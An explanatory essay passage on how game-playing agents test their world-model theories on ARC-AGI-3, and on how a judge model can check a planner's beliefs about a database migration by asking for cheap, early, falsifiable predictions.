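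*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that also stops a plan when a prediction fails, so every attempt to win tests its theory. But if the program has no concept for some feature of the game, no plan will include that feature or test it. The agent therefore records how each type of object responds to each action. These games involve no chance, so if the same action on the same type of object has different results, the theory must be missing something. The agent then explores that interaction, even if it sees no immediate benefit. Without this record, its score fell by 20 points. In the database case, a judge could similarly ask why the number of orders changes between two counts taken at night.

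By November 2026, stronger models scored almost as well without these aids. Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison using four newer models, and every arrangement averaged at least 98.7, including those without a program. With Claude Fable 5.2, automatic repair reduced the number of actions by 12% to 14% but cost about three times as much. The games had been public for months, so some may have been in the models' training data.

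In the same runs, with automatic repair, 31% to 45% of the plans that finished a level did so even though the program had made at least one wrong prediction. The second agent corrected the program, and the player continued with the same sequence of actions because the plan did not depend on the detail that was wrong.

### Which theories a judge can police

ARC-AGI-3 suits bottom-up checks unusually well. A program has to predict the next screen exactly, the result arrives one move later, and a wrong guess usually loses a few points. Few of the beliefs behind a company's plans are this easy to test, but some come close.

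| Theory | What it predicts | When the judge can know | What the test costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "success" entry means a full backup | A restored backup has every table | Before the migration | A few hours on a spare machine |
| Nobody uses the database at night | Row counts at 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. are equal | After one night | Two quick queries |
| Customers will put up with an hour's outage | Few of them cancel in the following months | Mostly after the migration | Some lost customers |
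| A modern server will make the company more competitive | Nothing definite | Perhaps never | Unclear |

A judge can check the first two theories because they lead to specific predictions that it can test early and with little effort. If a restored backup lacks a table, the planner can still blame the job's outdated list, but the belief that a "success" entry is enough is wrong whatever the cause. The test works because the theory rules out this result with few other assumptions.

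For the outage, the judge might look at what customers did after earlier outages, or ask the company to start with a ten-minute interruption. Either gives a partial answer before the company commits itself. The claim about competitiveness is too vague to refute. The judge can ask the planner to replace it with a more definite claim, such as that pages will load in half the time, and reject any irreversible step that depends on the vague version.
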